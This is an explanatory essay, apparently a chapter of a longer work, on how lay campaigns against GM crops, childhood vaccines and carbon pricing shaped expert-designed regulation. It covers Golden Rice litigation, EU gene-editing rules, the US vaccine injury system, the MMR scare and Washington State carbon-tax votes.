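Claire Robinson of the campaign site GMWatch objected in *Are GM food opponents stupid?* (2019) that the study seemed to confirm industry supporters' low opinion of their critics. The study does not test several of the critics' arguments. Its quiz covered general science and genetics, so somebody could fail it and still be right that a few companies own too many seed patents. Supporters had doubts too. In Gaskell's 1999 survey, half of the supporters who saw no risk in GM food still thought it threatened the natural order.

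The confidence is a bigger problem for experts than the low scores. Fernbach and colleagues point out that people who overrate their knowledge are less open to new information. Experts who try to explain a refuge to strong opponents may face listeners who think they already understand it. This also helps to explain why the Royal Society's verdict on Pusztai had so little effect. However, the Fernbach study looked at individuals and can't show that campaigning made anyone more confident.

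### Golden Rice

The Philippines reached a similar result by a different route. Golden Rice is genetically modified for its grain to produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A, and its developers intend it for poor children whose diet lacks the vitamin. Unlike herbicide-tolerant maize, it has an obvious benefit for the people who eat it. Activists destroyed field trials in 2013, according to *Philippines Leading in Regional Agri-biotech Research*, published by ISAAA, a non-profit that promotes biotech crops.

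In December 2015 the Philippine Supreme Court stopped field tests and imports of GM crops in a case about an insect-resistant eggplant. It reversed itself in July 2016 (Corpuz 2016, *Philippine Supreme Court Reverses Decision*). By then the government had rewritten its rules. In July 2021 regulators allowed farmers to grow Golden Rice commercially.

Masipag, a network of farmers and scientists, petitioned against both crops with Greenpeace and others in October 2022, and the Court of Appeals ruled for them on 17 April 2024. It revoked the permits because of a lack of "full scientific certainty" about the crops' effects, according to Philippine News Agency's *CA issues Writ of Kalikasan vs. Golden Rice, Bt Eggplant*. The phrase resembles the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full certainty is no reason to delay protection against serious harm. If approval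 requires full certainty, no crop can qualify, including ordinary ones.

Parts of the ruling are closer to what specialists want. GMA News reports that the court ordered agencies to submit stronger risk assessment procedures and concrete ways of monitoring the crops. Down To Earth's *What is golden rice* defends the judges, arguing that their critics ignored safety violations noted in the decision. But in *766 more national scientists academicians and top scientists signed* (2024), the Philippine national academy of science said that the ruling needlessly delayed crops that were already overdue.

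The Supreme Court was still reviewing the case in December 2025, and the ban still applied, according to Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025). Government projects to distribute Golden Rice had stopped. The litigation has stopped two named crops, but not GM crops in general. Philippine farmers were growing GM maize on 741,000 hectares, and in April 2026 regulators approved another GM rice, with extra iron and zinc.

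Industry has responded by approaching decision-makers directly. ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026) describes a two-day event for Philippine judges in the autumn of 2026, organised with CropLife Philippines, which represents the industry. Guests, including representatives of the Supreme Court and the Court of Appeals, visited a seed plant. The talks may well have been accurate, but if the Supreme Court now rules for Golden Rice, opponents will have a reason to distrust the decision, much as Europeans distrusted officials who both promoted and regulated GM crops.

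### Europe relaxes the rules for gene editing

Directive 2001/18 exempted plants produced by older methods, such as bombarding seeds with radiation to cause random mutations. It was unclear whether the exemption covered gene editing, in which scientists change DNA at a chosen place, often with the tool CRISPR and without adding a gene from another species. Confédération Paysanne and other groups took the question to court, and in 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that gene-edited plants must go through the full GM procedure. Many plant scientists thought this absurd, since a plant with many unknown mutations from radiation was exempt while a plant with a single deliberate one was not.

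The EU took eight years to change the rule. Parliament adopted Regulation 2026/1388 on 17 June 2026, and Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation* sets out its main terms. Plants with a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced will count as conventional once regulators verify that they qualify. Plants with larger or more complex changes will still need a risk assessment and an authorisation. At Parliament's request, plants engineered to tolerate herbicides or produce insecticides won't count as conventional. The regulation came into force on 16 July 2026 but applies only from 17 July 2028, and the European Commission says that the existing GM rules cover all these plants until then.

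Both sides have complaints. EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) carried the view that Parliament had failed to protect farmers and consumers, under a headline that legislators had abolished "minimum rights for consumers, breeders, food sector". Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, regret that Europe still has no comparable route for gene-edited animals and microorganisms. Older GM crops, which carry genes from unrelated species, get no relief.

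### Was the strict law a help?

The specialists' procedure became law in a stricter form, but they had wanted regulators to use it to tell safe crops from dangerous ones and act on the results. In Europe the results have rarely affected what farmers may plant, and monitoring plans produce no data on crops that nobody grows. Breeders who wanted case-by-case review as a route to market have good reason to think the campaign harmed them, and even a partial correction took twenty-five years.

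The American record weakens the case that expert proposals would have done better if the public had stayed calm. The EPA required refuges, usually a fifth of a farm's maize. But in 2002, when it was considering a new maize that killed rootworms, most of its scientific panel advised a refuge of half, because the toxin let too many of the insects survive. The agency still chose a fifth, and resistant rootworms turned up in Iowa fields in 2009. Farmers and seed companies disliked large refuges, and no group of voters cared enough to push for them.

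Ecologists' proposals fared better than breeders'. The ecologists' question about weeds and birds led to proper trials in Britain, which found a real effect in two of the three crops. The 2026 regulation keeps herbicide-tolerant plants under the strict rules, whether or not its drafters had those trials in mind. But the law still regulates the method of breeding, so a farmer can spray just as much on a conventionally bred herbicide-tolerant variety, which needs no GM approval.

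## What did parents' alarm about vaccines do to vaccine safety science?

Unlike most campaigners against GM crops, the American parents who organised against a whooping cough vaccine in 1982 wanted a safer product and money for injured children. They helped to write the law that still governs how the United States handles vaccine injuries. In 1998 a British doctor's claim about a different vaccine led to a long fall in vaccination and the return of measles. Parents were mostly wrong about the harm in both cases, and their mistakes have affected researchers who study the real side effects of vaccines ever since.

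### Vaccine Roulette

DPT was a single injection against diphtheria, pertussis (whooping cough) and tetanus. The pertussis part contained whole killed bacteria and often gave babies a fever. A 1981 American study of about 16,000 doses found that roughly one dose in 1,750 was followed by a convulsion. Those children recovered, but doctors disagreed about whether the vaccine also caused permanent brain damage very rarely.

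According to the review *Vaccine Hesitancy*, a 1974 study in Britain described 36 children who had severe neurological illnesses after whooping cough vaccination, the media dramatised such cases, and worried parents formed an association. Coverage fell from about 80% of children to about 30% within four years, and the first of three large whooping cough epidemics followed. The parents also won the Vaccine Damage Payments Act of 1979. *A Disability Act?*, a history of that law, quotes a *British Medical Journal* article which argued that a society asking people to accept a small risk for everyone's benefit should compensate anyone harmed, an argument that holds however small the risk is.

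In April 1982 an NBC station in Washington broadcast *DPT: Vaccine Roulette*. It opened with a heartbeat playing over pictures of severely disabled children, according to Discover's *Why Americans fear they're playing vaccine roulette*. Three parents who had seen it, Barbara Loe Fisher, Kathi Williams and Jeffrey Schwartz, founded Dissatisfied Parents Together, whose initials matched the vaccine's. The first Senate hearing took place 18 days after the broadcast, according to a student history project on NHDWebCentral. Schwartz, an environmental lawyer, argued that people could worry about both the vaccine and the disease.

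Other parents went to court. Vaxopedia's *About those lawsuits that almost put vaccine manufacturers out of business* (2019) quotes Alan Hinman, a senior federal immunisation official, who noted that suits increased in 1982 as the media took up the DPT vaccine's alleged hazards. According to the Supreme Court in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth*, families filed nine suits against DPT manufacturers between 1978 and 1981, and more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American manufacturers left the market, and the third estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine.

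American schools required the vaccine, and coverage stayed high. *COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy and patient self-advocacy* states that American parents also refused the vaccine in large numbers and that epidemics returned, but that describes Britain better. The danger in the United States was that supplies would soon run out, and a 1988 article in *Pediatrics*, *National Childhood Vaccine Injury Compensation Act*, judged that the whole immunisation programme had "almost fallen into shambles".

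### The 1986 Act

The shortage gave everyone a reason to bargain. Manufacturers wanted protection from lawsuits, paediatricians wanted a steady supply, and parents wanted compensation without giving up the right to sue. *How to Respond to Misinformation From the Anti-Vaccine Movement* reports that the American Academy of Pediatrics and Dissatisfied Parents Together both worked on the original draft of the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act, and calls the result a rare case of the two sides working together for children. President Reagan signed the Act in November 1986, though he publicly expressed reservations about the compensation scheme.

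Under the scheme, a family files a claim against the government rather than the company, and an official called a special master decides it. The special master starts from the Vaccine Injury Table, which lists vaccines, injuries and how soon each injury must appear. For example, if a child goes into anaphylactic shock within four hours of a measles vaccine, the law presumes the vaccine was responsible unless the government can show another cause. If the injury is not on the table, the family must prove that the vaccine probably caused it.

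The scheme pays for medical care and lost earnings, and up to $250,000 for pain and suffering. It also pays the family's lawyers, even if the claim fails, as long as the family had a reasonable basis for it. The money comes from a tax on each dose of 75 cents for each disease the vaccine prevents. Families can reject an award and sue, but in *Bruesewitz* the Supreme Court ruled that they cannot argue that the vaccine's design was unsafe.

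The Jerusalem Post's *US health secretary Kennedy launches new push on vaccine injuries* puts total awards since 1988 at roughly $5 billion for about 12,300 claims. Many of these awards are settlements in which the government concedes nothing, so the number of claims is not a count of people injured by vaccines.

The Act also requires doctors to record the manufacturer and lot number of each dose, give parents written information, and report certain illnesses that follow a vaccination. Manufacturers must report too. Since 1990 these reports have gone to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), an earlier example of the kind of incident reporting that AI safety researchers now propose. Anyone can send a report without showing that the vaccine was to blame. James Laidler, an anaesthetist, once tested the system by reporting that a flu vaccine had turned him into the Incredible Hulk,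 and VAERS accepted the report.

### RotaShield

A system that accepts such reports can only suggest where to look, but in 1999 that was enough. American doctors had been using RotaShield, the first vaccine against rotavirus, since autumn 1998. Rotavirus is a gut infection that causes severe diarrhoea in infants. In the trials, five of about 10,000 vaccinated infants had developed intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into the next and blocks it, compared with one of about 4,600 unvaccinated infants. A difference that small could easily have been due to chance.

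By early July 1999, VAERS had received 15 reports of intussusception after RotaShield, 12 of them in infants who fell ill within a week of a dose. Doctors had given about 1.5 million doses, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) calculated that 14 to 16 infants would have developed the condition within a week of a dose by coincidence. The 12 reports were fewer than that, but doctors report only some of the illnesses they see, so there were probably many more cases. Most of the reported cases had followed the first dose.

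The CDC asked doctors to stop using RotaShield in mid-July. Its researchers then compared 429 infants who had intussusception with 1,763 who did not. The risk was about 22 times the normal level in the 3 to 14 days after a first dose, which meant one extra case for every 5,000 to 10,000 infants vaccinated. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in October.

The RotaShield case changed how companies test rotavirus vaccines. The makers of the next two each ran a trial with more than 60,000 infants, large enough to detect a risk like RotaShield's, and both vaccines were in use by 2006. The delay was harmful because rotavirus was killing roughly half a million children a year, mostly in poor countries, where even RotaShield would have saved far more infants than it harmed.

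### Were the parents right?

The campaigners' own evidence was weak. In 1987 the Alaska chapter of the parents' group sent state legislators its *Summary of Severe Adverse Reactions to State Mandated Immunizations*, which listed 25 reactions that parents had described on a questionnaire, 24 of them to DPT. Sixteen came from the Kenai Peninsula, including seven from the small town of Soldotna. Only one came from Anchorage, where about two in five Alaskans lived, so the list probably reflects where the chapter's members had friends rather than where reactions were most common.

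Better evidence came from genetics. In 2006 Samuel Berkovic and colleagues in Australia tested 14 patients with epilepsy and disability that doctors had blamed on the whooping cough vaccine. Eleven had mutations in SCN1A, a gene that helps nerve cells control electrical signals. In all nine cases where the parents could also be tested, neither had the mutation, so it had arisen by chance around conception. Most of the patients had Dravet syndrome, a severe epilepsy that usually begins at about six months, when babies are having their first vaccines.

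Fever can set off a first seizure in a child with Dravet syndrome, so the vaccine may sometimes have made the illness start earlier. A 2010 follow-up study looked at 40 people with the syndrome. Twelve had their first seizure within about two days of a vaccination, on average eight weeks earlier than the others, but they did not end up more disabled. These studies are small and can't account for every child in the lawsuits, but they explain why honest parents saw a healthy baby fall ill straight after an injection that hadn't caused the disability.

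Parents had been right that the whooping cough vaccine was harsh and that a gentler one was possible. Japan had used one since 1981, and American infants began to receive a purified version in the 1990s. It causes fewer fevers and seizures, but its protection fades faster, which contributed to the total of more than 48,000 American cases in 2012, the most since 1955.

In 1995 the government narrowed the table's definition of brain injury after DPT, which made those claims harder to win. The parents' group is now the National Vaccine Information Center, and *How to Respond to Misinformation* describes Fisher as a key figure in the anti-vaccine movement. Helping to write the law did not win her over to vaccination, but the compensation scheme and VAERS continued without her approval.

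### Twelve children

Andrew Wakefield, a doctor at the Royal Free Hospital in London, published a paper in *The Lancet* in February 1998 about 12 children who had bowel problems and had lost skills, most of whom had an autism diagnosis. The parents of eight had linked the change in their child to the MMR vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella. The paper stated that it had not proved a link, but at a press conference Wakefield recommended giving the three vaccines separately. He was not the first doctor to lead a movement against a vaccine. Some early opponents of smallpox vaccination were doctors at the fringes of the profession, according to *A World without Measles and Rubella*.

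Twelve cases without a comparison group can't show much, because parents often first notice autism in the year after the first MMR dose. Suppose 540,000 British children have the vaccine and one in 200 develops signs of autism at a random time in the following year. Even if the vaccine had nothing to do with it, about 2,700 families would notice signs within the year, about 225 of them within a month of the injection.

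In England, MMR coverage at age two fell from 92% in 1995–96 to 80% in 2003–04. One local case helps separate the effect of campaigning from that of Wakefield's paper. The *South Wales Evening Post* campaigned on parents' fears about MMR in 1997, before his paper appeared. Over the following year, uptake fell by about 14% where the newspaper circulated and by about 2% in the rest of Wales.

Large studies soon contradicted Wakefield. Danish researchers followed 537,303 children and reported in 2002 that those who had received MMR were no more likely to develop autism than those who had not. Anders Hviid and colleagues did a similar study in 2019 with 657,461 Danish children, of whom 6,517 developed autism. The rate was 7% lower among the vaccinated children, and the margin of error excluded an increase of more than about 2%. In Yokohama, Japan, autism diagnoses kept rising after the country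 stopped using the combined vaccine in 1993.

Japan had stopped using MMR because one mumps strain in its vaccine sometimes caused meningitis. British officials had replaced brands containing the same strain in 1992. So regulators had found and dealt with a real side effect of MMR six years before the scare, without much public attention.

In 2004 the journalist Brian Deer revealed that Wakefield had taken money from lawyers preparing a case against the manufacturers, and ten of Wakefield's co-authors withdrew the paper's interpretation. *The Lancet* retracted the full paper in February 2010, after Britain's medical regulator found that Wakefield had acted dishonestly, and he lost his licence that May.

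Measles had returned by then. Confirmed cases in England and Wales rose from 56 in 1998 to 1,370 in 2008. An epidemic around Swansea, in the *Evening Post*'s area, produced about 1,200 reported cases in 2012 and 2013 and killed a 25-year-old man. Many of the patients were teenagers who had missed the vaccine as toddlers.

### Mercury

American officials tried to prevent a similar scare. Thimerosal, a preservative containing mercury, had been in some vaccines since the 1930s. When the Food and Drug Administration added up the doses on the childhood schedule, it found that a baby could receive 187.5 micrograms of mercury by six months. This exceeded one federal safety guideline for methylmercury, the form found in fish. Thimerosal breaks down into ethylmercury, which the body clears faster and for which nobody had set a limit.

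On 7 July 1999, about a week before the CDC suspended RotaShield, the American Academy of Pediatrics and the Public Health Service asked manufacturers to remove thimerosal from vaccines as soon as possible, though they said they had no evidence of harm. They also advised delaying the first hepatitis B dose for newborns whose mothers were not infected. According to a 2007 essay by the vaccine scientist Paul Offit, around one hospital in ten then stopped vaccinating newborns against hepatitis B altogether, and a three-month-old in Michigan whose mother was infected died of the disease. Offit wrote that parents asked why officials would remove something harmless.

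The case for removing thimerosal was that someone else would have made the same calculation, and officials would have looked worse if they had withheld it. The decision gained them little trust. Almost all routine childhood vaccines were free of thimerosal by 2001, and autism diagnoses continued to rise, but campaigners still treated its removal as an admission of guilt. Neal Halsey, the paediatrician who had pressed hardest for the change, had to explain publicly that he did not think vaccines caused autism after a 2002 magazine headline suggested he did.

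For RotaShield, officials could name a specific injury and soon gave its approximate frequency, but on thimerosal they could offer only reassurance, along with an action that seemed to contradict it.

### The people who study side effects

Thomas Verstraeten, a CDC epidemiologist, examined the medical records of more than 100,000 American children to see whether thimerosal had harmed them. His early analyses showed weak links with some developmental problems, but the links were inconsistent across health insurers' records. He presented these results to a closed meeting of experts in June 2000. Campaigners obtained the transcript, and it became the centrepiece of "Deadly Immunity", a 2005 article by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., then an environmental lawyer. The article accused officials of hiding the truth to protect drug companies.

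Verstraeten had complained in a 2004 letter to *Pediatrics* that both sides had misused his work. He wrote that his result neither confirmed nor refuted a link, and that the question needed more study. He had meanwhile taken a job with a vaccine manufacturer, which did not help his credibility. *A Broken Trust*, a journalist's account, reports that vaccine experts were receiving death threats by the time Kennedy's article appeared, and that the main American health agencies made no effort to answer it. Both magazines that ran the article later corrected several errors.

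Researchers became wary of publishing preliminary findings. In a 2018 *New York Times* essay, the science journalist Melinda Wenner Moyer reported that some vaccine scientists were censoring themselves and playing down unwelcome results for fear of feeding distrust. Researchers showed the same caution when a few people developed lasting symptoms after COVID-19 vaccination. Resia Pretorius, a South African physiologist studying blood clots in such patients, told *Science* in January 2022 that "everyone is tiptoeing around it", and that clinicians and researchers she had spoken to wanted to avoid the subject.

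There is little systematic evidence about how often vaccine safety researchers face hostility from colleagues. In a study published in 2022, Ety Elisha and colleagues interviewed doctors, nurses and researchers who were critical of vaccines. The interviewees described trouble getting grants, calls for their dismissal, retracted papers and self-censorship. However, they had all chosen to speak as critics, and some of the papers may have deserved retraction. A 2021 *Nature* survey covered a wider group, 321 scientists who had spoken to the media about COVID-19, and found that 15 per cent had received death threats. That survey measured hostility from the public, and no comparable survey of vaccine safety researchers seems to have measured hostility from colleagues.

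The evidence on funding is firmer. Four leading vaccine specialists, Daniel Salmon, Walter Orenstein, Stanley Plotkin and Robert Chen, wrote in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2024 that the CDC's vaccine safety budget had stayed at about $20 million a year. Official reviews between 1991 and 2012 had examined 234 possible links between vaccines and illnesses, and found too little evidence to confirm or reject 179 of them. The four specialists proposed paying for more research from the compensation fund, which had a surplus of more than $4 billion.

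Aaron Siri, a lawyer who has worked for Kennedy and for anti-vaccine groups, presented their article as an admission that nobody had studied vaccines properly. Within days, an argument for more safety research had become evidence for vaccine opponents, which helps explain why experts seldom make such arguments in public. The research budget is also small because safety studies of old vaccines earn nobody a profit, and officials who regard a vaccine as safe have little reason to pay for another study.

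### Kennedy's health department

Kennedy became health secretary in February 2025 and in June dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, the outside experts who advise the CDC on vaccines. Once the CDC adopts them, the committee's recommendations influence which vaccines insurers cover and which the government buys for children from poorer families. The Jerusalem Post reports that many of the new members shared Kennedy's views. The new committee voted to end the long-standing recommendation that every newborn get a hepatitis B vaccine, according to Georgetown CCF's *Court order presses pause on new ACIP committee* (2026).

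In January 2026 the CDC cut several vaccines from the list it recommends for every child, including those against flu, hepatitis A and rotavirus. Officials had taken Denmark as a model, but KFF's *The White House Takes Another Shot at Changing U.S. Childhood Vaccine Recommendations* found that Denmark's schedule covers only 10 diseases, while most European countries cover 15 or more. Truthout's *Judge blocks CDC childhood vaccine changes made by RFK Jr. panel picks* quotes Hviid, the Danish researcher who led the 2019 autism study, as saying the change did not make sense scientifically.

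The American Academy of Pediatrics, which had helped to draft the 1986 Act, sued with other medical groups. On 16 March 2026 Judge Brian Murphy blocked the new schedule, set aside the new committee's votes and barred 13 of Kennedy's appointees from serving. He found that Kennedy had picked "distinctly unqualified" people and ignored a law requiring balanced committees (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments*). The government appealed only against the ban on the appointees, and accepts in its *Defendants Motion to Expedite Appeal* (2026) that the earlier schedule stays in force whatever the outcome. At the hearing in October, the chief appeals judge, David Barron, complained that Murphy had not explained why the law allowed him to block the appointees.

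The president then bypassed the committee, signing an order on 10 August 2026 that recommended vaccines against 11 diseases for every child. The CDC had recommended vaccines against 18 in 2024, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Delivers Gold Standard Childhood Vaccine Recommendations for Americans* (2026). AJMC (2026) notes that this was the list the court had suspended. The order also calls for MMR to be given as three separate injections, as Wakefield advised in 1998. No company is licensed to sell single vaccines for the three diseases in the United States, and KFF notes that no European country recommends them over the combined one. *Trump Adds Flexibility to Childhood Vaccine Schedule in Attempt to Combat Autism* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the president said the combined vaccine might be "quite lethal".

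Murphy's ruling protected the older expert recommendations but left nobody to update them. The committee has not met since March. The government argued in its motion that no newly licensed vaccine for flu, COVID-19 or respiratory syncytial virus could be added to the schedule in the meantime. IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026) adds that the committee had been unable to consider an extra early measles dose for infants during the current outbreak. Medical societies have published their own advice, which Jason Goldman, a former president of the American College of Physicians, called a necessary "Band-Aid". The department is taking nominations for new members until 31 December.

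In KFF's polls, 63% of Americans trusted the CDC for reliable vaccine information in 2023, and 50% did in the autumn of 2025. Some of the agency's former leaders now share the doubts, including Demetre Daskalakis, who ran its immunisation centre until he resigned in August 2025. He advises doctors to check other sources before they believe its website. The United States had more than 2,000 measles cases in 2025, the most in over thirty years, but the proportion of children starting school with both MMR doses had already been falling since the pandemic, before Kennedy took office.

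Kennedy's supporters are dissatisfied too. In September 2026 he told members of Children's Health Defense, the anti-vaccine group he founded, who were frustrated with his pace that moving too fast in government gets you sued. *RFK Jr. questions vaccine safety at anti-vaccine organization gathering* (Owens, 2026) reports that he promised them studies of vaccine ingredients, timing and links to autism.

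The following month his department opened a National Institutes of Health clinic to treat and study people who report illness after vaccination. It also proposed paying doctors to report suspected injuries to VAERS. Vaccine safety researchers had wanted more money for such work, but the payments will probably raise the number of reports whether or not vaccines have become less safe. The clinic could still find a real side effect, as the CDC did in 1999. Its doctors would then have to convince colleagues such as Amesh Adalja, a spokesman for the Infectious Diseases Society of America, who told Owens that he has "zero confidence in anything that comes from his department".

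## Did climate protest carry expert proposals into law?

Vaccine safety researchers had to deal with a lay movement, but American climate experts had little lay movement behind them in 2009, when they took a carefully designed bill to Congress that few people outside Washington could have described.

### A bill without a movement

The bill would have set up cap and trade, in which companies need a permit for every tonne of greenhouse gas they emit and the government issues fewer permits every year. Companies can trade the permits, so the cuts happen where they cost least. Suppose one power station can cut a tonne for $10 and another for $50. If permits sell for $30, the first station cuts an extra tonne and sells its spare permit to the second. Each is $20 better off, and total emissions are the same as without the trade.

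Economists had devised the scheme, and John McCain, the Republican presidential candidate in 2008, had repeatedly sponsored bills of this kind. In 2007 a group of large companies and environmental organisations launched the US Climate Action Partnership (USCAP) to get one passed. Members paid $100,000 a year, and their chief executives took part in long negotiations over details such as who would get free permits. USCAP published a blueprint in January 2009, and on 26 June the House of Representatives passed a similar bill by 219 votes to 212. In the Senate, supporters needed 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. The Democratic leader, Harry Reid, gave up in July 2010 without holding a final vote.

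In *Naming the Problem*, the Harvard political scientist Theda Skocpol (2013) compares this failure with the health insurance reform that the same Congress passed in March 2010. She gives some of the credit for health reform to Health Care for America Now, a national network of unions and community groups. Each organisation on its steering committee had to contribute two staff members and at least half a million dollars in money or other resources. After a Republican won a Massachusetts Senate seat in January 2010 and the Democrats lost their sixtieth vote, the network's local groups pressed nervous members of Congress to pass the reform. The climate bill had no such network when it stalled a few months later.

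Climate campaigners were well funded. Foundations committed more than $1.1 billion over five years to a new organisation, ClimateWorks, whose priorities included a cap on emissions. Skocpol thinks climate donors spent more in total than health reformers did, and that most of the climate money went to experts, lobbying and advertising. One campaign sent about 200 organisers to 28 states and spent around $50 million on advertisements promising better jobs, less pollution and more security, but it began only after the House had voted on the bill. Opponents called the bill "cap and tax" and said it would cost a family up to $3,100 a year. In a Rasmussen poll in May 2009, 24% of Americans said they understood what cap and trade meant.

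Skocpol also thinks USCAP's environmental groups were in a weak bargaining position. A company could negotiate inside the partnership while its trade association lobbied against the result. The environmental groups had no alternative to a deal, so they kept making concessions.

Eric Pooley of the Environmental Defense Fund, a USCAP member, replied in Grist's *Why the climate bill failed* that the partnership was meant to be only one part of the campaign. He credits it with breaking big business's effective veto and getting the bill through the House. He thinks the outside campaign failed because there was too little time to build a movement before the political opportunity passed, and because President Obama put health care first. Pooley also admits that many environmental groups with strong local networks stayed out because the bill's contents did not excite them. That supports Skocpol's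 argument more than he seems to notice, since USCAP had settled those contents without the groups' members.

David Roberts, also writing in Grist, found a bigger flaw in her comparison. The health network won over no Republican senators and only had to hold together Democrats who already wanted a bill. Democrats from coal and oil states did not want a cap on carbon, so a climate network would have had to change their minds or those of Republicans, which is much harder. A reply in Time added that health reform was itself an insider bargain.

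Skocpol argued in Grist's *Learning from the cap and trade debate* that the cap-and-trade bill had never been close to passing. Some supporters believed that Obama could have forced it through with 51 votes by using special budget rules, but in April 2009 more than two dozen Democratic senators had voted for a Republican measure that ruled this out. She concluded that only pressure from voters in their own states would change these senators' minds.

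Roberts is probably right that a better network would not have won 60 votes in 2010. Skocpol's case is stronger as advice for the following decade, and Slow Boring's *What is the climate left doing?* says climate donors followed that advice. The article argues that this was a mistake, because defenders of existing law nearly always win in Congress and a narrow defeat doesn't necessarily mean the strategy was bad.

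Industry lobbying mattered too. In *Learning from past climate policy failures*, the economist Kyle Meng describes how he and Ashwin Rode estimated the effect of lobbying on the bill. They worked out how much each listed company stood to gain or lose, matched this with lobbying records, and used prediction market prices to measure the bill's chances. Companies spent over $700 million lobbying on the bill, some of it in favour. Meng and Rode estimated that lobbying by listed companies lowered the bill's chances by 13 percentage points overall. Traders must have thought the bill had a real chance in the summer of 2009, a view Skocpol would dispute.

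Congress passed its first major climate law, the Inflation Reduction Act, in 2022. By then, activism had helped make climate a Democratic priority. Young members of the Sunrise Movement had occupied the office of the Democratic leader Nancy Pelosi in 2018, and most Democratic presidential candidates had promised large climate programmes. But two senators, Chuck Schumer and Joe Manchin, settled the final text in private, and it contained subsidies for clean energy instead of the cap or tax on carbon that economists had proposed.

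### Two carbon taxes in Washington State

In 2016 voters in Washington State could have adopted almost exactly the carbon tax that economists recommend. Initiative 732 would have taxed carbon dioxide at $15 a tonne in the first year and $25 in the second, with slow increases after that. Yoram Bauman, the economist who led the campaign, meant it to be revenue-neutral, with all the money returned through cuts in other taxes. The initiative would have cut the sales tax by one percentage point, almost abolished a tax on manufacturers, and paid rebates to low-income working families.

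The sums were small for an ordinary household. Burning a gallon of petrol releases about 8.9 kilograms of carbon dioxide, so a tax of $25 a tonne adds about 22 cents a gallon. A family that used 1,000 gallons a year would pay $220 more for petrol and get it back from the sales tax cut if it spent $22,000 on taxable goods.

Some of the initiative's fiercest critics were groups that wanted action on climate change. Inside Climate News' *Washington State Voters Reject Nation’s First Carbon Tax* reports that a coalition of environmental groups, unions and communities of colour had already been working on its own plan, which would have spent the revenue on clean energy and on places with heavy pollution. The coalition said it had sought a compromise but Bauman's group would not give up the tax swap. Front and Centered, an alliance of 60 social justice and community groups, opposed the initiative.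 PBS's *Washington's carbon tax doesn't address environmental justice* presents the argument that a law without economic fairness would make the long-term goals harder to reach. State officials forecast that the swap would lose money, which its supporters disputed.

Washington voters rejected the tax by 59.25% to 40.75% (Washington State, *November 8, 2016 General Election Results*, 2016). Of the state's 39 counties, it won only King County, which contains Seattle, and the small San Juan County.

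The movement itself wrote the next proposal, Initiative 1631, in 2018. It would have charged polluters $15 a tonne, rising by $2 a year, and spent the money on clean energy, water, forests and affected communities. Unions, tribes and most of the environmental groups backed it. Crosscut's *Washington voters reject carbon fees for second time* (2018) reports that an early October poll had 50% in favour and 14% undecided. Supporters raised about $15 million. Opponents, largely oil companies and their trade association, raised more than $31 million, a record for a campaign against an initiative in the state. In the election, 43.4% voted yes, so the proposal must have lost some of its October supporters as well as most of the undecided voters.

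The movement's version therefore did less than three points better than the economist's. The comparison is unfair to the movement in one way, because the oil industry spent far more in 2018 than anyone had spent against Bauman. But it is hard to argue that the groups' refusal caused Initiative 732 to fail, since it lost by more than 18 points.

Anderson, Marinescu and Shor (2023), in *Can Pigou at the Polls Stop Us Melting the Poles?*, studied both votes precinct by precinct. The average voter's opposition came partly from expecting higher energy bills. Ideology, measured by each precinct's votes on other initiatives, explained 90% of the differences between precincts. In an earlier version of the paper, they estimated that the campaigns had lowered support to about 20 points below what surveys would have predicted, and found that conservatives preferred the tax swap while liberals preferred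 the spending plan.

Three years later, in 2021, state legislators passed a carbon price without asking voters. The law was a form of cap and trade, with the revenue going to projects much like those in Initiative 1631. Front and Centered opposed this law too. In 2024 opponents put repeal on the ballot, and about 62% voted to keep the law. By then it was paying for bus travel, among other things, so repeal would have taken something away from people. This fits Skocpol's recommendation that a climate law should give ordinary people visible benefits that build support for it.

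### London in the spring of 2019

Climate campaigners often cite Britain as the place where protest worked, but the order of events supports this less than it seems to. In April 2019 Extinction Rebellion, a civil disobedience group, occupied parts of central London for more than a week. Before the end of June, Britain was legally required to reach net zero by 2050, meaning it must remove as much greenhouse gas from the air as it still emits.

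| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2008 | The Climate Change Act requires an 80% cut in emissions by 2050 and creates the Climate Change Committee, a panel of expert advisers |
| March 2016 | Energy minister Andrea Leadsom tells MPs that the government expects to put a net zero target into law |
| 15 October 2018 | Ministers ask the committee when Britain should reach net zero |
| 31 October 2018 | Extinction Rebellion launches |
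| 15–25 April 2019 | It occupies Waterloo Bridge, Oxford Circus and other sites, and police make more than 1,100 arrests |
| 1 May 2019 | The House of Commons declares a climate emergency |
| 2 May 2019 | The committee recommends net zero by 2050 |
| 12 June 2019 | Theresa May, the outgoing prime minister, accepts the advice |
| 27 June 2019 | The new target becomes law |

UK ministers asked the Committee on Climate Change for advice on a net-zero target in October 2018, two weeks before Extinction Rebellion launched. The request followed a UN scientific report on what it would take to keep warming to 1.5°C. The committee had been working on its advice for six months when protesters blocked Waterloo Bridge in April 2019. It judged that reaching net zero by 2050 would cost 1–2% of national income in that year, the same range Parliament had accepted for the earlier target of an 80% cut in emissions.

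Extinction Rebellion had demanded net zero by 2025, which no serious analyst thought possible, and ministers instead chose the date experts had proposed. MPs met another of the group's demands by declaring a climate emergency without a vote, but the declaration had no legal force. The group also wanted a citizens' assembly whose decisions would bind the government. Six parliamentary committees commissioned an assembly of 108 randomly chosen people, but it could only advise.

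The protests may still have changed how fast the government moved. It accepted the advice within six weeks, even though Philip Hammond, the chancellor, had warned that the target could cost over £1 trillion. MPs approved the target after a 90-minute debate, again without a vote. Sam Nadel writes in *Just Stop Oil may be reviled* that British concern about climate change reached record levels in 2019 after the disruption, although school strikes and the committee's report were in the news at the same time. Theresa May also wanted a legacy before she left office in July.

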